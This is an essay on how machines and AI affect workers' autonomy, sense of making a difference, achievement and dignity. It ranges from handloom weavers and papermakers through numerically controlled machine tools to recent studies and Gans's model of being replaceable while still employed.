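Early economists judged machinery mostly by its effect on jobs and wages. David Ricardo told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, then added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1821 saying he had changed his mind. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think the distress of the handloom weavers probably influenced him. But Ricardo still wrote little about who held power in a workshop, so Acemoglu and Johnson turn to Thompson for that.

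A handloom weaver decided when to work and how hard. In the good years, from about 1780 to 1800, weavers reportedly worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings. Thompson describes households where children wound the bobbins, the family sat down to meals when it chose, and "work did not prevent conversation or singing". In a factory the owner set the hours and supervised the workers closely. Thompson thought that a man who entered one, however poor he had been, fell in status to "a servant or a 'hand'".

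Weaving was fairly easy to learn, so the weavers' independence depended more on the piece rate than on rare skill. By the 1830s they were apparently working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, though still at home and unsupervised. They could still set their own hours, but they could no longer afford to work less. A guaranteed income would have given them back their four-day week, but it would not have changed the rules inside a factory.

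Wages may indicate how much the weavers valued their independence. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about 20 shillings a week and a cotton factory worker about 10. By 1820 the weaver earned only 8s. 3d. and the factory worker 10s. 4d., yet the number of handloom weavers had risen to about 240,000. The historian David Landes saw them as men "unwilling to trade their independence for the better-paid discipline of the sheds". If he was right, they were giving up a fifth of a factory wage to stay independent.

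Few handloom weavers could choose factory work. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, fewer than one for every twenty people at a handloom, and owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that independence may partly explain why weavers stayed at their looms, but stress that Lancashire offered little other work. A record of men turning down factory jobs would be much better evidence that they valued independence than the number who kept weaving by hand.

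Not all machinery was used in factories. The jenny, a small spinning machine, fitted in a cottage. Cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee, which reported in 1780, that jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor", while the rich generally owned the patent machines, which also spun cotton. The owners put the patent machines in factories, where they could decide who used them and on what terms. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that even in factories, the machines did not require the long hours and harsh discipline, which the owners chose to impose.

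### Robert's papermaking machine

Hand papermakers were highly skilled but had little control over their pace, almost the reverse of handloom weavers. Their trade kept strict time long before machines arrived. In the crews that Rosenband (2022) describes in *Industriousness and its discontents*, a vatman dipped a wire mould into warm pulp about 3,000 times a day, shaking it each time so that the fibres closed into a sheet. A coucher transferred six or seven sheets a minute from the mould to a pile of felts, and a layman later peeled them off. A day's work was twenty of these piles, called posts, and an English act of 1796 allowed half an hour for each. At the Montgolfier family's mill in Annonay, France, a bell rang at 3.45 in the morning and work ended at seven in the evening.

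As a group, the skilled men did control the trade itself. They reserved apprenticeships for relatives, charged newcomers fees and walked out of mills whose owners broke the trade's customs. An English manufacturer testified in 1837 that owners of traditional mills had been "very much at the mercy of the men".

In 1799 Nicolas-Louis Robert, an inspector of personnel at a French mill, patented a machine that formed paper on a continuously moving loop of wire mesh. His former employer, Saint-Léger Didot, said that the paperworkers' conduct had disgusted them both, and that Robert had set out "to seek the means of fabricating paper without their aid". By 1830, paperworkers in the Vaucluse, in southern France, were also sure that the machine had been meant to ruin them and not to increase profits.

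Rosenband also argues that an owner who only wanted to save money had more to gain from cheaper rags than from lower wages, since rags made up 47.5% of costs at James Whatman's English mill in 1784–85 and wages 14%. But a vatman's daily wage in Kent nearly doubled between 1792 and 1804, and demand for paper was soaring while hand crews still made their usual six reams a day. A walkout was also expensive, because it left a mill full of rags with nobody to turn them into paper. Owners could want control for the sake of profit, and Didot's statement does not separate control from profit.

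Mills still needed skilled people after the machine was introduced, to judge the pulp, the finish and the right weather for drying. But in the mill of William Joynson, a leading English manufacturer, the owner now decided who those people would be. Joynson reported in 1865 that he had trained all of his roughly 630 workers.

### Numerically controlled machine tools

The historian David Noble made a similar case about twentieth-century engineering in *Forces of Production* (1984). He studied machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists traditionally guided the cut. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate this.

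*Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of teaching notes on an essay by Noble, describes two methods of automating machine tools. In record-playback, which General Electric invented in 1946–47, a machinist made a part while the machine recorded his movements, which it then repeated. In numerical control, which the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed from 1949, a mathematical description of the part was converted into commands for the cutting tool. Record-playback needed a machinist for every new recording, whereas numerical control let managers give the planning to programmers in an office. Braverman described this separation of planning from work.

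Industry took up numerical control, and Noble argued that managers liked it because it gave them power over the shop floor. The early costs support him up to a point. The military spent $62 million on development alone, but the machines performed poorly and were too expensive for small private firms. The developers also assumed the software would be trivial, because they did not realise how much machinists knew. A firm spending its own money might well have preferred to record a good machinist's movements.

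But the Air Force was subsidising the machines, so their high price does not show how much private firms would have paid for control. Managers may also have chosen numerical control for its precision. A recording reproduces the machinist's mistakes as well as his skill, and it cannot produce a shape he has not cut. Noble accepted that record-playback had technical shortcomings at first, as well as political and institutional obstacles. Managers could therefore have chosen numerical control for aircraft parts even if they did not care about controlling how machinists worked.

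B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, gave a simpler commercial explanation in a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984. He wrote that small workshops bought numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Skilled handwork was still profitable for smaller batches, and a specialised machine was better for larger ones. He had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought the machinist now controlled both the planning and the cutting. He conceded that aerospace firms had separated planning from cutting.

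The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that Kuttner was wrong about who owned the machines, since plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of them. But Fallows thought Noble had exaggerated by implying that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers. The Society for the History of Technology describes the reception of Noble's book as "distinctly polarized".

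If Kuttner's account of his own trade is right, machinists in small workshops kept control of planning while using the same kind of machine that aerospace managers used to take it from their machinists. The machine's design made it easier for managers to move planning to an office, but they still had to decide to do so.

### Which tasks AI could take over

Studies of AI at work often begin with AI exposure, the degree to which current or near-term AI could do a task or greatly speed it up. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared exposure with how workers feel about their tasks. In the study, 202 American workers rated 171 tasks they knew well. They answered 33 questions about meaning, including whether they were free to decide how to do the task. The researchers then extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks by having a language model, GPT-4o, answer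 as a worker would.

Among computer-based tasks, the more exposed ones, such as an art director's basic layout, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed ones, such as counselling students, scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting people in person, building relationships and social connection. The differences could be small, since the researchers counted any statistically significant gap of at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

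Ranjit and colleagues inferred exposure from patents, counting a task as exposed if it ranked in the top quarter of a patent-based index. A patent shows that somebody has invented something relevant, but not that any employer uses it. The survey also did not follow workers over time, so it cannot show that anyone became less free after AI arrived. When they repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, they found the same results for happiness and freedom, but not for creativity. The link with freedom is therefore a reason to expect AI to reduce autonomy, but not evidence that it already has.

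The freedom in such a task can consist of many small decisions. In an interview, *The real risk of AI* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the journalist Sarah O'Connor describes Petr, who translates subtitles from English into Czech. Czech has a formal and an informal word for "you", so he has to judge how well two characters know each other and when they should switch. Jokes are harder still, and he finds the challenge satisfying. If Petr had to start from a machine's draft, he could still change any line, but he would be reacting to the machine's translation instead of working out his own.

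O'Connor does not think every job is worth mourning. Almost 15 years ago she interviewed people at one of Amazon's first British warehouses, and many told her they felt treated like robots. The workers had little autonomy to lose, and she concluded that actual robots might as well do the work.

AI could even increase a worker's autonomy if she chose which tasks to give it. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from the same 202 workers to find out which tasks they would hand over. Workers rated how pointless a task felt using five statements, such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". When a task's pointlessness score was one standard deviation higher, workers' wish to have AI do all of it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought such tasks needed less human involvement. Ratings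 could differ a good deal between tasks in the same job. A nurse rated interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, but recording medical information and vital signs as less meaningful.

Together, the two papers suggest that AI is not especially likely to take the tasks that workers would give up. Seven ratings, including freedom, distinguished exposed tasks from the rest, but none of the five statements about pointlessness did. This comparison has the same weaknesses as the patent index. Workers also answered the question about delegation without being told what would happen to their jobs. Someone who would gladly hand over loan applications might answer differently if processing them was most of her job. A task can also feel pointless but still matter, such as keeping a patient's records.

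Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to expose to AI, often before workers have had a say.

### Motivation and boredom after using AI

Using AI for one task may also change how people feel about the next. In 2025 Suqing Wu and colleagues reported four experiments with about 3,500 people, who did office tasks such as writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both without help. According to Fortune (2025), motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20% when people went from using ChatGPT to working alone. The researchers attributed these changes to people becoming disconnected from the work when they did not feel fully in charge of what they had produced.

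Another of their results makes this explanation less convincing. Gülen (2025), in *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?*, reports that people's sense of control rose once they stopped using AI, when they also became more bored. If losing control had caused the boredom, regaining it should have helped. Perhaps writing alone felt slow after writing with ChatGPT, in which case a manager could not prevent the boredom just by giving people more say. The experiments also had people do one task right after another, so they do not show whether the boredom would last for months in a real job.

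By contrast, *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* (2026) links collaboration with AI to higher engagement at work, partly because employees found the work more meaningful and felt more confident in their creativity. Employees may have more freedom than experimental participants to use AI only where it helps, which could explain the difference. But people who are already engaged in their jobs may also be keener to try AI.

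### Choosing AI and being told to use it

Suppose two translators use the same AI system on the same manuals. One asked for it and turns it off for the chapters she enjoys. The other has orders to start every page from its draft. If only the second translator is unhappy, the software alone cannot be the reason.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested something close to this. They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of working:

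| Way of working | What the student did | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only | Accepted or rejected the results | Ideas, outline, draft and editing |
| Student plans | Ideas and outline, then accepted or rejected the rest | Draft and editing |
| Shared throughout | Worked with ChatGPT at every stage | Worked with the student at every stage |

All three groups took about the same time, but students who only approved the results were less satisfied than the others. Their stories also scored 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale than those of students who shared the work throughout. Students who planned their stories gave up nearly all the drafting but were still more satisfied than those who only approved the results. This suggests that people may mind losing the important decisions more than losing the labour.

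The rules for the approval group were deliberately strict, and its students were told not to contribute any ideas. None of the students in the experiment chose their way of working, so it shows that having decisions to make matters, but not whether agreeing to the arrangement matters too. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a 2026 literature review, argues that agreement does matter. It suggests that workers with discretion over AI may reorganise their jobs around more meaningful and inventive work, while workers in rigid workflows may just comply. This is plausible, but a direct test would have to let a randomly selected group of workers choose their arrangement and impose one on the rest.

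Workers who are free to choose how they use a tool can still have complaints about it. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, ran an experiment with professional illustrators. AI helped them improve a picture quickly at first, but it sharply reduced how much they gained from continued effort. A significant number chose to save time and accept a lower final quality. An illustrator who loved the last hours of polishing would have less reason to do them, even though nobody had told her to stop, while another might be happy to finish early.

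A choice can also be unrealistic. An employer might tell translators that AI is optional and then set deadlines that nobody can meet without it. A translator who then used AI would have chosen it in a sense, but she would be right to blame the employer.

Employers sometimes have good reasons to insist on how work is done. If AI produces safer radiation treatment plans, a specialist's wish to plan by hand does not outweigh the patient's interest. Shared work also needs a common pace. In a hand paper mill, an apprentice who failed to stir the vat regularly could spoil the paper for the whole crew. Skilled paperworkers rarely disputed the exhausting basic quota of twenty posts a day, because they and the masters had long accepted it. They fought hardest when masters tried to change wages or customs without involving them.

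Their example supports a demand for a say in the rules, which is more modest than a demand to work without rules. A translator could reasonably accept a compulsory AI check on safety warnings if she and her colleagues had helped decide where it was needed, but object to the same check if her manager had introduced it without asking anyone.

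## Being replaceable while still employed

A translator might learn that a machine can now translate manuals as well as she can, though her employer has no plans to buy it. She would keep her income, her skill and a say in how she works, but she would know that readers could get equally good manuals without her.

The Go player Lee Sedol was in roughly this position after the computer program AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in March 2016. He had been world champion 18 times and could have gone on playing other people, but he announced his retirement in November 2019, as Danaher and Nyholm recount in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020). He told reporters that even if he became number one, he would no longer be at the top. AlphaGo's existence had apparently taken away his reason to enter ordinary tournaments, even though the program did not compete in them.

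### Gans's model

The economist Gans (2026) argues in *Replaceable but Employed* that a worker can lose something to a machine even if nobody ever uses it. In his model, a worker values pay, producing something useful, and the difference his own performance makes. The worker judges that difference by comparing what he produces with what would have happened without him. *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on the paper, calls that alternative the "perceived fallback". Before the machine, the fallback might have been a worse process or nobody at all. A capable machine improves the fallback, so less of the result depends on the worker, even though the result is just as useful.

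The lowest wage a worker will accept can be written as R − U − D, where R is the pay she would want for meaningless work, and U and D are the amounts of money that producing something useful and making a difference herself are worth to her, respectively. The figures below are illustrative.

| £ an hour | Before the machine | Once it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pay she would want for meaningless work (R) | 60 | 60 |
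| Value to her of usefulness (U) | 10 | 10 |
| Value to her of making a difference (D) | 10 | 0 |
| Lowest wage she will accept (R − U − D) | 40 | 50 |

Suppose the machine costs £45 an hour to run. A translator who used to accept £40 now wants £50, because the machine's existence has made her job less attractive. That is the only reason the machine now costs less than she does, since her work has become no harder and the machine no cheaper to run.

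The inventor can profit from the loss of meaning. A translator now costs the employer £50 an hour, so the inventor can charge just under £50 for a machine that costs £45 to run, and keep nearly £5. If the translator were still willing to work for £40, the employer would have no reason to use the machine. The employer used to pay £40 and is now about £10 worse off. In the model, the translator is neither better nor worse off, because £40 had only just made the job worth taking. Together, the three lose £5 an hour, before counting what the inventor spent on development.

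Gans also concludes that inventors may be drawn to automating the more meaningful, lower-paid task. Suppose the translator also checks price lists for £48 an hour, work she finds meaningless. A machine to check them, also costing £45 an hour to run, would save society £3 an hour and earn its inventor at most £3. The translation machine leaves society £5 an hour worse off but can earn its inventor £5, so the inventor builds that one.

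Some employers will never buy the machine, perhaps because it would cost them £55 an hour to run. They keep their translators but now have to pay £50 for work that used to cost £40. Output and employment stay the same, and nobody gains anything to offset the loss. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

If a contract fixes the wage, the worker bears the loss instead. Suppose one of these employers had agreed years ago to pay £50. The translator was getting £10 more than the minimum she would have accepted, a surplus economists call a rent. Once the machine exists, £50 is the minimum she would accept, so she has lost the whole £10 and her employer has lost nothing. Her wage, hours and output are unchanged, so no employment survey would show the loss. If the contract had fixed her pay at £44, she could have lost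 only £4 before resigning became the better choice, and her employer would have had to raise her pay to keep her.

### Doubts about the model

The translator can demand £50 only if she has a better job to go to. If machines can also do the other jobs open to her, those jobs have lost meaning too, and she may have to accept £40 again. The £45 machine then stays unused, and she is worse off by the equivalent of £10 an hour, even though her job looks the same as before. This case seems closer to what generative AI might do than the case of a machine for a single trade, and the loss would be harder to detect from wages.

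The inventor's earnings also depend on what people believe about the machine. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Gans distinguished a machine's quality from its "public salience", roughly how aware people are of what it can do. A better machine improves the product, while publicity only weakens the human alternative. If a demonstration had only half convinced the translator that she was replaceable, D would be £5, she would accept £45, and the inventor would earn nothing. A more spectacular demonstration of the same machine could earn the inventor up to £5 an hour.

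According to SmarterArticles, Gans counts the meaning workers feel as part of their welfare, even if it rests on a belief that a truthful demonstration would correct. This is debatable. If a machine could already do the translator's job without her knowing, the demonstration corrected her mistake. Many people would rather know the truth, even if they were happier before.

People were also replaceable long before capable machines existed. A nurse knows that if she resigns, the hospital will probably hire someone about as good, yet most nurses do not conclude that their work makes no difference. One possible reason is that the new nurse has to leave another job, where somebody will miss her, whereas a developer can copy software without taking it from anyone. A simpler explanation is that nurses rarely compare themselves with a possible replacement. Even when a machine could do her job, the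 translator's work makes some difference, because it saves her employer the cost of running the machine.

*The New Social Image* (2026) gives the model only partial support. In its experiment, participants judged what their jobs would be like alongside AI systems that differed in competence and in how readily they acted without being asked. On average, people rated the impact of their own work at 2.90 when the AI was both highly competent and highly proactive, and between 3.45 and 3.71 in the other three combinations. A competent AI that waited for instructions therefore changed the ratings little. If ability alone removed the sense of making a difference, it should have lowered them more. But the jobs were imagined, and a real worker has longer to think about what the machine could do.

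Evidence from workplaces mostly concerns machines already in use. SmarterArticles cites a study of twenty European countries by Milena Nikolova and colleagues, who found that work felt less meaningful in industries that adopted more robots. Robot numbers rose almost fivefold between 2005 and 2020, which corresponded to a 3.5% loss of meaningfulness for the average worker. That is a small effect for such a large change, and it includes any effect of the robots changing people's tasks.

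Automation may now threaten more people who find their work satisfying and meaningful. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares two estimates of which occupations machines could take over. In the 2013 estimate, the most automatable jobs tended to be those that workers found less satisfying and meaningful. This was no longer true in the 2023 estimate, where the exposed occupations included teachers and therapists.

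Workers differ in what they want from a job, though, and *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) stresses that the link between work and meaning varies widely. In the survey reported in *What is Work For?* (2026), 23% of respondents valued their job mainly for belonging or socialising, and 17% for recognition and prestige. An unused machine leaves workers' colleagues in place, so for many people D may already be close to zero, and Gans's mechanism would hardly affect them.

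### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm approach the loss through the idea of achievement. They name four things that determine how great an achievement is, each a matter of degree:

1. **The value of the result.** A neutral result, such as winning at Go, can count, but a more valuable one counts for more.
2. **The person's contribution.** She must have played a significant part in causing the result, and not just been lucky. A lottery winner has not achieved her wealth.
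3. **The cost of her commitment.** This includes effort, time, attention and stress. A professional may find a marathon easier than a beginner does, but she has paid for it with years of training.
4. **Whether she acted voluntarily.** This is not essential, since a person who finished a marathon at gunpoint would still have achieved something.

An achievement gap opens when a machine produces a valuable result that no human can claim as an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation weakens the first three conditions for achievement even for people who keep their jobs. A worker who maintains machines is like a member of a touring musician's road crew, who helps make the concert possible but doesn't perform. A warehouse picker who follows a route planned by an algorithm has no chance to use foresight or creativity. Even supervisors can lose some of their claim to achievement. AlphaGo's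 designers, for example, built the program but did not work out its winning moves.

Danaher and Nyholm expect the reply that automation creates new burdens, which might restore the third condition. An Uber driver no longer has to look for passengers or plan routes, but may drive longer hours to earn a decent wage. They answer that extra effort does not help if it goes into a less valuable task or serves no purpose. They are right about the driver, whose longer hours are a sign of bad pay. Their claim about maintenance is less convincing. A technician who keeps a vaccine plant running may solve more varied problems than someone who used to fill vials by hand, and contribute to many more doses. The road crew seem secondary because the audience came to hear the musician, but people don't buy vaccines because of who filled the vials.

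In all these examples, machines do part of the work. A translator who works beside an unused machine still produces a good manual through her own voluntary effort, so she meets all four conditions. Lee Sedol could also have met them by winning more tournaments. The achievement gap therefore doesn't explain what either of them lost, although Danaher and Nyholm begin with Sedol's case.

A person can achieve something without making a difference to whether it happens. If a lifeguard saves a child whom another lifeguard would have saved a second later, she has achieved a rescue, although the child would have lived without her. Gans's worker cares whether the outcome depended on him, while Danaher and Nyholm are concerned with whether he brought it about. A machine that could replace him but sits unused threatens only what Gans's worker cares about, because he still brings about the outcome himself.

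### Extensions and critics

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates the weak claim that automation may open gaps in achievement from the strong claim that it may reduce the possibilities for achievement on balance. If AI takes over a biologist's routine measurements and she uses the time to test twice as many hypotheses, a gap has opened in one part of her job while her chances of achievement have grown in another. Danaher and Nyholm's examples support the weak claim. To establish the strong claim, someone would have to weigh the achievements people lose against those they gain.

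In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) also lists Tigard and Vacek as critics. Tigard objects to the comparison with a "responsibility gap", where blame seems fitting but nobody deserves it. A matching gap for achievement would need a result for which praise seems fitting but nobody deserves it. Tigard argues that this never happens. If a machine did everything, there was no human achievement to praise, and if praise does seem fitting, some person deserves it. He accepts that automation threatens achievement at work, so his objection is mostly to the word "gap". He may also be wrong about AlphaGo, since a spectator could admire a brilliant move and want to praise someone for it, only to learn that the designers had not thought of it.

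Knell and Rüther argue that if machines did all the work, a "striving gap" would open as well as an achievement gap. Even if a meaningful life depends on aiming at valuable things, whether or not one attains them, they think it is irrational to aim at something with no realistic chance of success. In the Greek myth, Sisyphus has to roll a boulder uphill forever, and it always rolls down again, so at some point he can no longer sensibly intend to leave it at the top. In the same way, people could not sensibly intend to contribute to work that machines did entirely. This argument applies to full automation, whereas the translator can realistically expect to finish her manual and so can go on striving. Knell and Rüther are also cautiously optimistic that people could find meaning in a world without work.

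Rüther later generalised the idea to "meaningfulness gaps", which Scripter describes as the loss of many kinds of meaning, not only achievement, when AI automates a task. Such losses probably do occur, but the claim is close to the familiar point that jobs provide several goods at once. The narrower idea about achievement is more useful because its four conditions can help identify what a particular person has lost.

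### A climber, a doctor and an author

People who value an activity lose little when a machine can produce the same result, while people who value the result lose much more. A cable car can put someone on a summit with far less trouble than climbing, so a climber's effort makes no difference to that result. But he wanted to climb the mountain, and no cable car can do that for him. A porter who carries medicine to a hut on the same summit wants the medicine to arrive. Once the cable car is running, his walk is arbitrary effort, which Danaher and Nyholm say adds nothing to an achievement. Sedol seems to have wanted to be the best player of any kind, and he lost that to AlphaGo, though he might have been expected to resemble the climber.

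Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of every 100 patients correctly and an automated system gets 90 right. If the hospital leaves the system off for her sake, ten more patients in every hundred get a wrong diagnosis. Gans's worker merely stops making a difference, but this doctor working alone is worse for patients than the system. If she cares about being useful, she has a strong reason to want it on, even though she will lose something she valued. She may still be able to contribute, even though the system is more accurate than she is. If they make different mistakes and together get 95 right, her judgement adds five correct diagnoses per hundred patients.

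The author gives an AI a plot and characters, rejects most of what it writes and rearranges the rest. A film director also gets credit for work that actors and camera operators carry out, so directing can clearly be an achievement. How much the author has achieved depends on what she decided. If she planned the ending and threw out forty drafts that didn't make it convincing, the ending is largely hers. If a reader admires a metaphor that she merely accepted from the AI, she can claim good taste, but hardly the metaphor. The four conditions therefore let her claim some parts of the book and not others. The students who planned a story and left the drafting to ChatGPT were more satisfied than those who only approved its results, so people may feel this difference themselves.

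### Wanting to be needed

Gans's D grows as the alternative gets worse, which has an uncomfortable implication. The only doctor in a remote village makes an enormous difference, and she makes less of one when a second doctor arrives. If making a difference is good for her, she apparently has a reason to hope that no other doctor comes.

A wish to be needed can mean two things. A nurse may want to be the person who helps, given that people are ill, or she may want there to be people who cannot manage without her, which requires somebody to stay in need. If a vaccine emptied her ward, a nurse with the first wish might miss the work but would still choose the vaccine, while one with the second would have a reason to regret it.

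Being needed may be good for a person while the need lasts, even though this gives no one a reason to prolong the need. In the same way, courage is good in a fire, but nobody should start a fire so that others can be brave. Teachers and parents accept this, since they succeed when a child can manage alone. They also have a consolation that the translator lacks, because they helped the child become independent.

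After the machine arrives, readers still need translated manuals, but they no longer need the translator in particular. She can still fulfil her wish to help them, but she could be indispensable only if they had no other way of getting a manual, and they have no reason to want that for her sake. The Luddite objection is weak on this point because she could have kept what she lost only at the readers' expense.

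The translator may have a better complaint about power. The owners of hand paper mills had to respect the trade's customs because they could not make paper without the men. An employer who could replace the translator with a machine can ignore her opinion, even without using the machine. A guaranteed income would protect her from poverty, but not from being ignored at work. This complaint does not depend on anyone remaining in need, and an employer could meet it by giving staff a formal say in decisions.

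Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* uses 18th-century aristocrats as a case study because they were rich, did not work for pay and did not regard work as a source of meaning. They show that a person can do without being useful to an employer, but they are poor evidence that people can do without being needed, since an aristocrat typically had tenants, servants and relatives who depended on him.

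Some needs are for a particular person. A girl who wants her father to read to her wants him, not the best available reading, so a machine with a better voice is no substitute. Her father can be glad that she wants him without wishing that she had nobody else.

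## Dignity and respect at work

A translator who learns that a machine could do her job may say that it has taken away her dignity. She could mean the equal worth every person has as a person, the esteem people earn by being useful or good at something, or decent treatment at work, such as hearing the truth from an employer and having a chance to answer. She can lose esteem because of a machine, and an employer can treat her badly, but it is hard to see how anything could reduce her worth.

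### Equal worth

The modern idea of equal worth owes most to Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished dignity from price. If something has a price, people can accept something else of equal value in its place, but nothing can take the place of something that has dignity. Kant thought that people have dignity because they can work out what they ought to do and act on it. Skill and hard work, he wrote, have a market price. On this view a machine could make a knitter's skill worth nothing to a hosier without affecting the knitter's dignity. The argument runs as follows:

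1. Every person has equal worth, whatever he or she can do.
2. A machine can change what people do, how well they do it compared with the alternatives, and what others will pay for it.
3. None of these affects a person's worth.
4. Therefore no machine can reduce anyone's worth. A worker who says that automation has injured her dignity must mean that people treat her as if she had no worth, or that she has lost esteem.

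An employer comes closer to breaking Kant's rule against treating people merely as means when he has a translator approve a sentence every ninety seconds than when he replaces her with a machine. A critic could argue that replacing her breaks the rule too, but an employer who replaces a translator no longer uses her at all.

A better reply starts from Kant's view that people have a duty to develop their talents. Someone who never has to do anything difficult may leave her abilities undeveloped, so automation could harm her without reducing her dignity. But Kant let people choose which talents to develop, so this duty is no reason to preserve translation in particular, and a translator on full pay for life would have more time to fulfil it.

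Equal worth can be little comfort to someone who feels useless. But if people have equal worth, she still matters as much as anyone else, even though she has lost something. It would be dangerous for a hospital or a government to believe that people matter less when a machine can do their work.

### Esteem for a contribution

Axel Honneth's theory of recognition traces the value of work to the esteem that people earn by contributing. In *Three Normative Models of Work*, the philosopher Nicholas Smith contrasts this theory with an instrumental view, which treats work as a means of producing what people need. On the instrumental view, a machine that saves labour is simply a gain. Honneth also held that people need mutual respect, because everyone in a market economy depends on services that others provide. He thought this respect required, among other things, a living wage.

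Automation can reduce esteem for workers in two ways. A translator may contribute less than she used to, so readers have less to thank her for. Or she may contribute just as much without anyone noticing, as when she corrects a dangerous mistake in a machine's draft and readers credit the software. The second loss is unfair in a way the first is not, because she has earned credit that she doesn't receive.

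The philosopher Michael Sandel uses the term "contributive justice" for a fair chance to contribute and recognition for doing so. People can reasonably ask for both, though nobody has a right to be admired. Gardels's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* recounts a discussion in which Sandel blamed much popular anger on the prestige given to people who manage money rather than to those who make goods or care for others. During the pandemic, people hung banners thanking delivery workers, grocery clerks and carers, but later went back to overlooking them.

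The economist Daron Acemoglu asked who would decide what counts as a contribution. He feared that intellectual elites would, and complained that opera gets subsidies while heavy metal, which came out of working-class pubs, gets taxed. Sandel wanted citizens to debate the question and to reconsider rules such as taxing wages more heavily than capital gains. Public debate is a reasonable way to decide, but a vote to raise a carer's pay cannot make people admire her. The banners also suggest that admiration does not last without a change in pay or power.

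### Decent treatment

Suppose two publishers buy the same translation system and each gives its translator full pay for life. The first tells its translator about the system a year ahead, explains why it is being brought in, and asks her which manuals still need a person. The second secretly records its translator's corrections for months to train the system, and she finds out when her password stops working. Only the second translator has been wronged, and since the system and the pay are the same in both cases, the fault lies in how her publisher treated her.

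Machines can still make bad treatment easier. If software assigns the work, measures it and ends the contract, no manager has to face the worker or give her a reason. Smith, writing before generative AI, described a related worry that workers had become less likely to help make the decisions that affected them, and that the people who made those decisions had become less accountable. Full pay would not give a worker an explanation, but a law or a union agreement could require one.

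### Self-esteem without a job

In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) use the philosopher David Sachs's distinction between self-esteem and self-respect. People with self-esteem take pride in their attainments or advantages, while people with self-respect want others to acknowledge their rights and resent attempts to exploit or degrade them. A translator could lose self-esteem because she thought she was no longer much good at anything, but still have enough self-respect to be furious with a publisher who deceived her.

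Cordasco and Véliz describe four ways people get self-esteem from work and ask what would happen to each if AI did the work better.

| Source of self-esteem | Their example | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Providing for oneself and a family | A janitor | A basic income means that his family no longer needs his wage |
| Status | A novelist who wants to impress her friend | The profession may lose its prestige |
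| Using a rare ability | Sherlock Holmes | He can still enjoy solving mysteries, but others no longer need him to |
| Serving a greater good | A radiologist who detects cancer early | The machine serves her patients better |

The janitor's case is awkward for the compensation test because the guaranteed income takes away his reason for pride, whereas money usually makes up for part of a loss. The example comes from the political scientist Charles Murray, who thought that such a man did something important by supporting his family in a hard job. The loss is real for people who feel as the janitor does, though it would be odd to keep families insecure so that their breadwinners could be proud.

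Cordasco and Véliz then ask whether a society could protect self-esteem by keeping AI out of certain jobs. They think this would fail because the janitor would know he had been given his job as a favour, which could be humiliating. He might persuade himself that he was still needed, but they argue that self-esteem has value in itself only if it rests on true beliefs. They compare false self-esteem to life in Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives people any experience they like while they achieve nothing.

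This argument relies on imagined cases and may apply too broadly. Many European farmers depend on subsidies that governments pay partly to keep them farming, but they can still be proud of a good harvest. Workers may also not see a rule as a favour if it has another purpose, such as keeping a person responsible for a patient's care. The argument is strongest against jobs that exist only to make workers feel useful.

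Cordasco and Véliz recommend designing AI to work with people, and describe two sources of self-esteem outside work. In a life of play, people take on unnecessary obstacles for their own sake, as golfers do when they use a club instead of dropping the ball into the hole. In a life of excellence, an idea from Aristotle, people try to be good friends, parents and citizens, and might use time they now spend at work to take part in citizens' assemblies. A parent or a friend can be useful to others without competing with a machine, so a life of excellence preserves more of what work offered than a life of play does.

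They add that most people may never get the chance to live this way. Inequality could prevent it, or women and minorities could end up doing the caring while powerful people play. AI could also automate the meaningful parts of jobs and leave the dreary parts, leaving people with neither good work nor free time.

### Catholic teaching on work

Catholic teaching values work for a reason that does not depend on anyone's esteem. In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), Pope John Paul II distinguished work in the objective sense (what people produce and the technology they use) from work in the subjective sense (the person who does it). He argued that work gets its value mainly from the person, so a street sweeper's work has the same basic dignity as a banker's. He also held that people become, in a sense, more fully human by working. He called technology an ally of the worker, but warned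 that it could become almost an enemy if it took away people's satisfaction, creativity and responsibility, or their jobs.

John Paul II listed the loss of satisfaction and creativity separately from the loss of jobs, so he accepted a version of the Luddite objection. But he counted almost any purposeful human activity, paid or unpaid, as work. By that definition, a laid-off translator who teaches a neighbour Spanish is still working. His account is therefore a better argument against idleness than against automation, although he also called unemployment an evil in every case. Readers can accept that work changes the person who does it without sharing his belief that people take part in God's creation through work.

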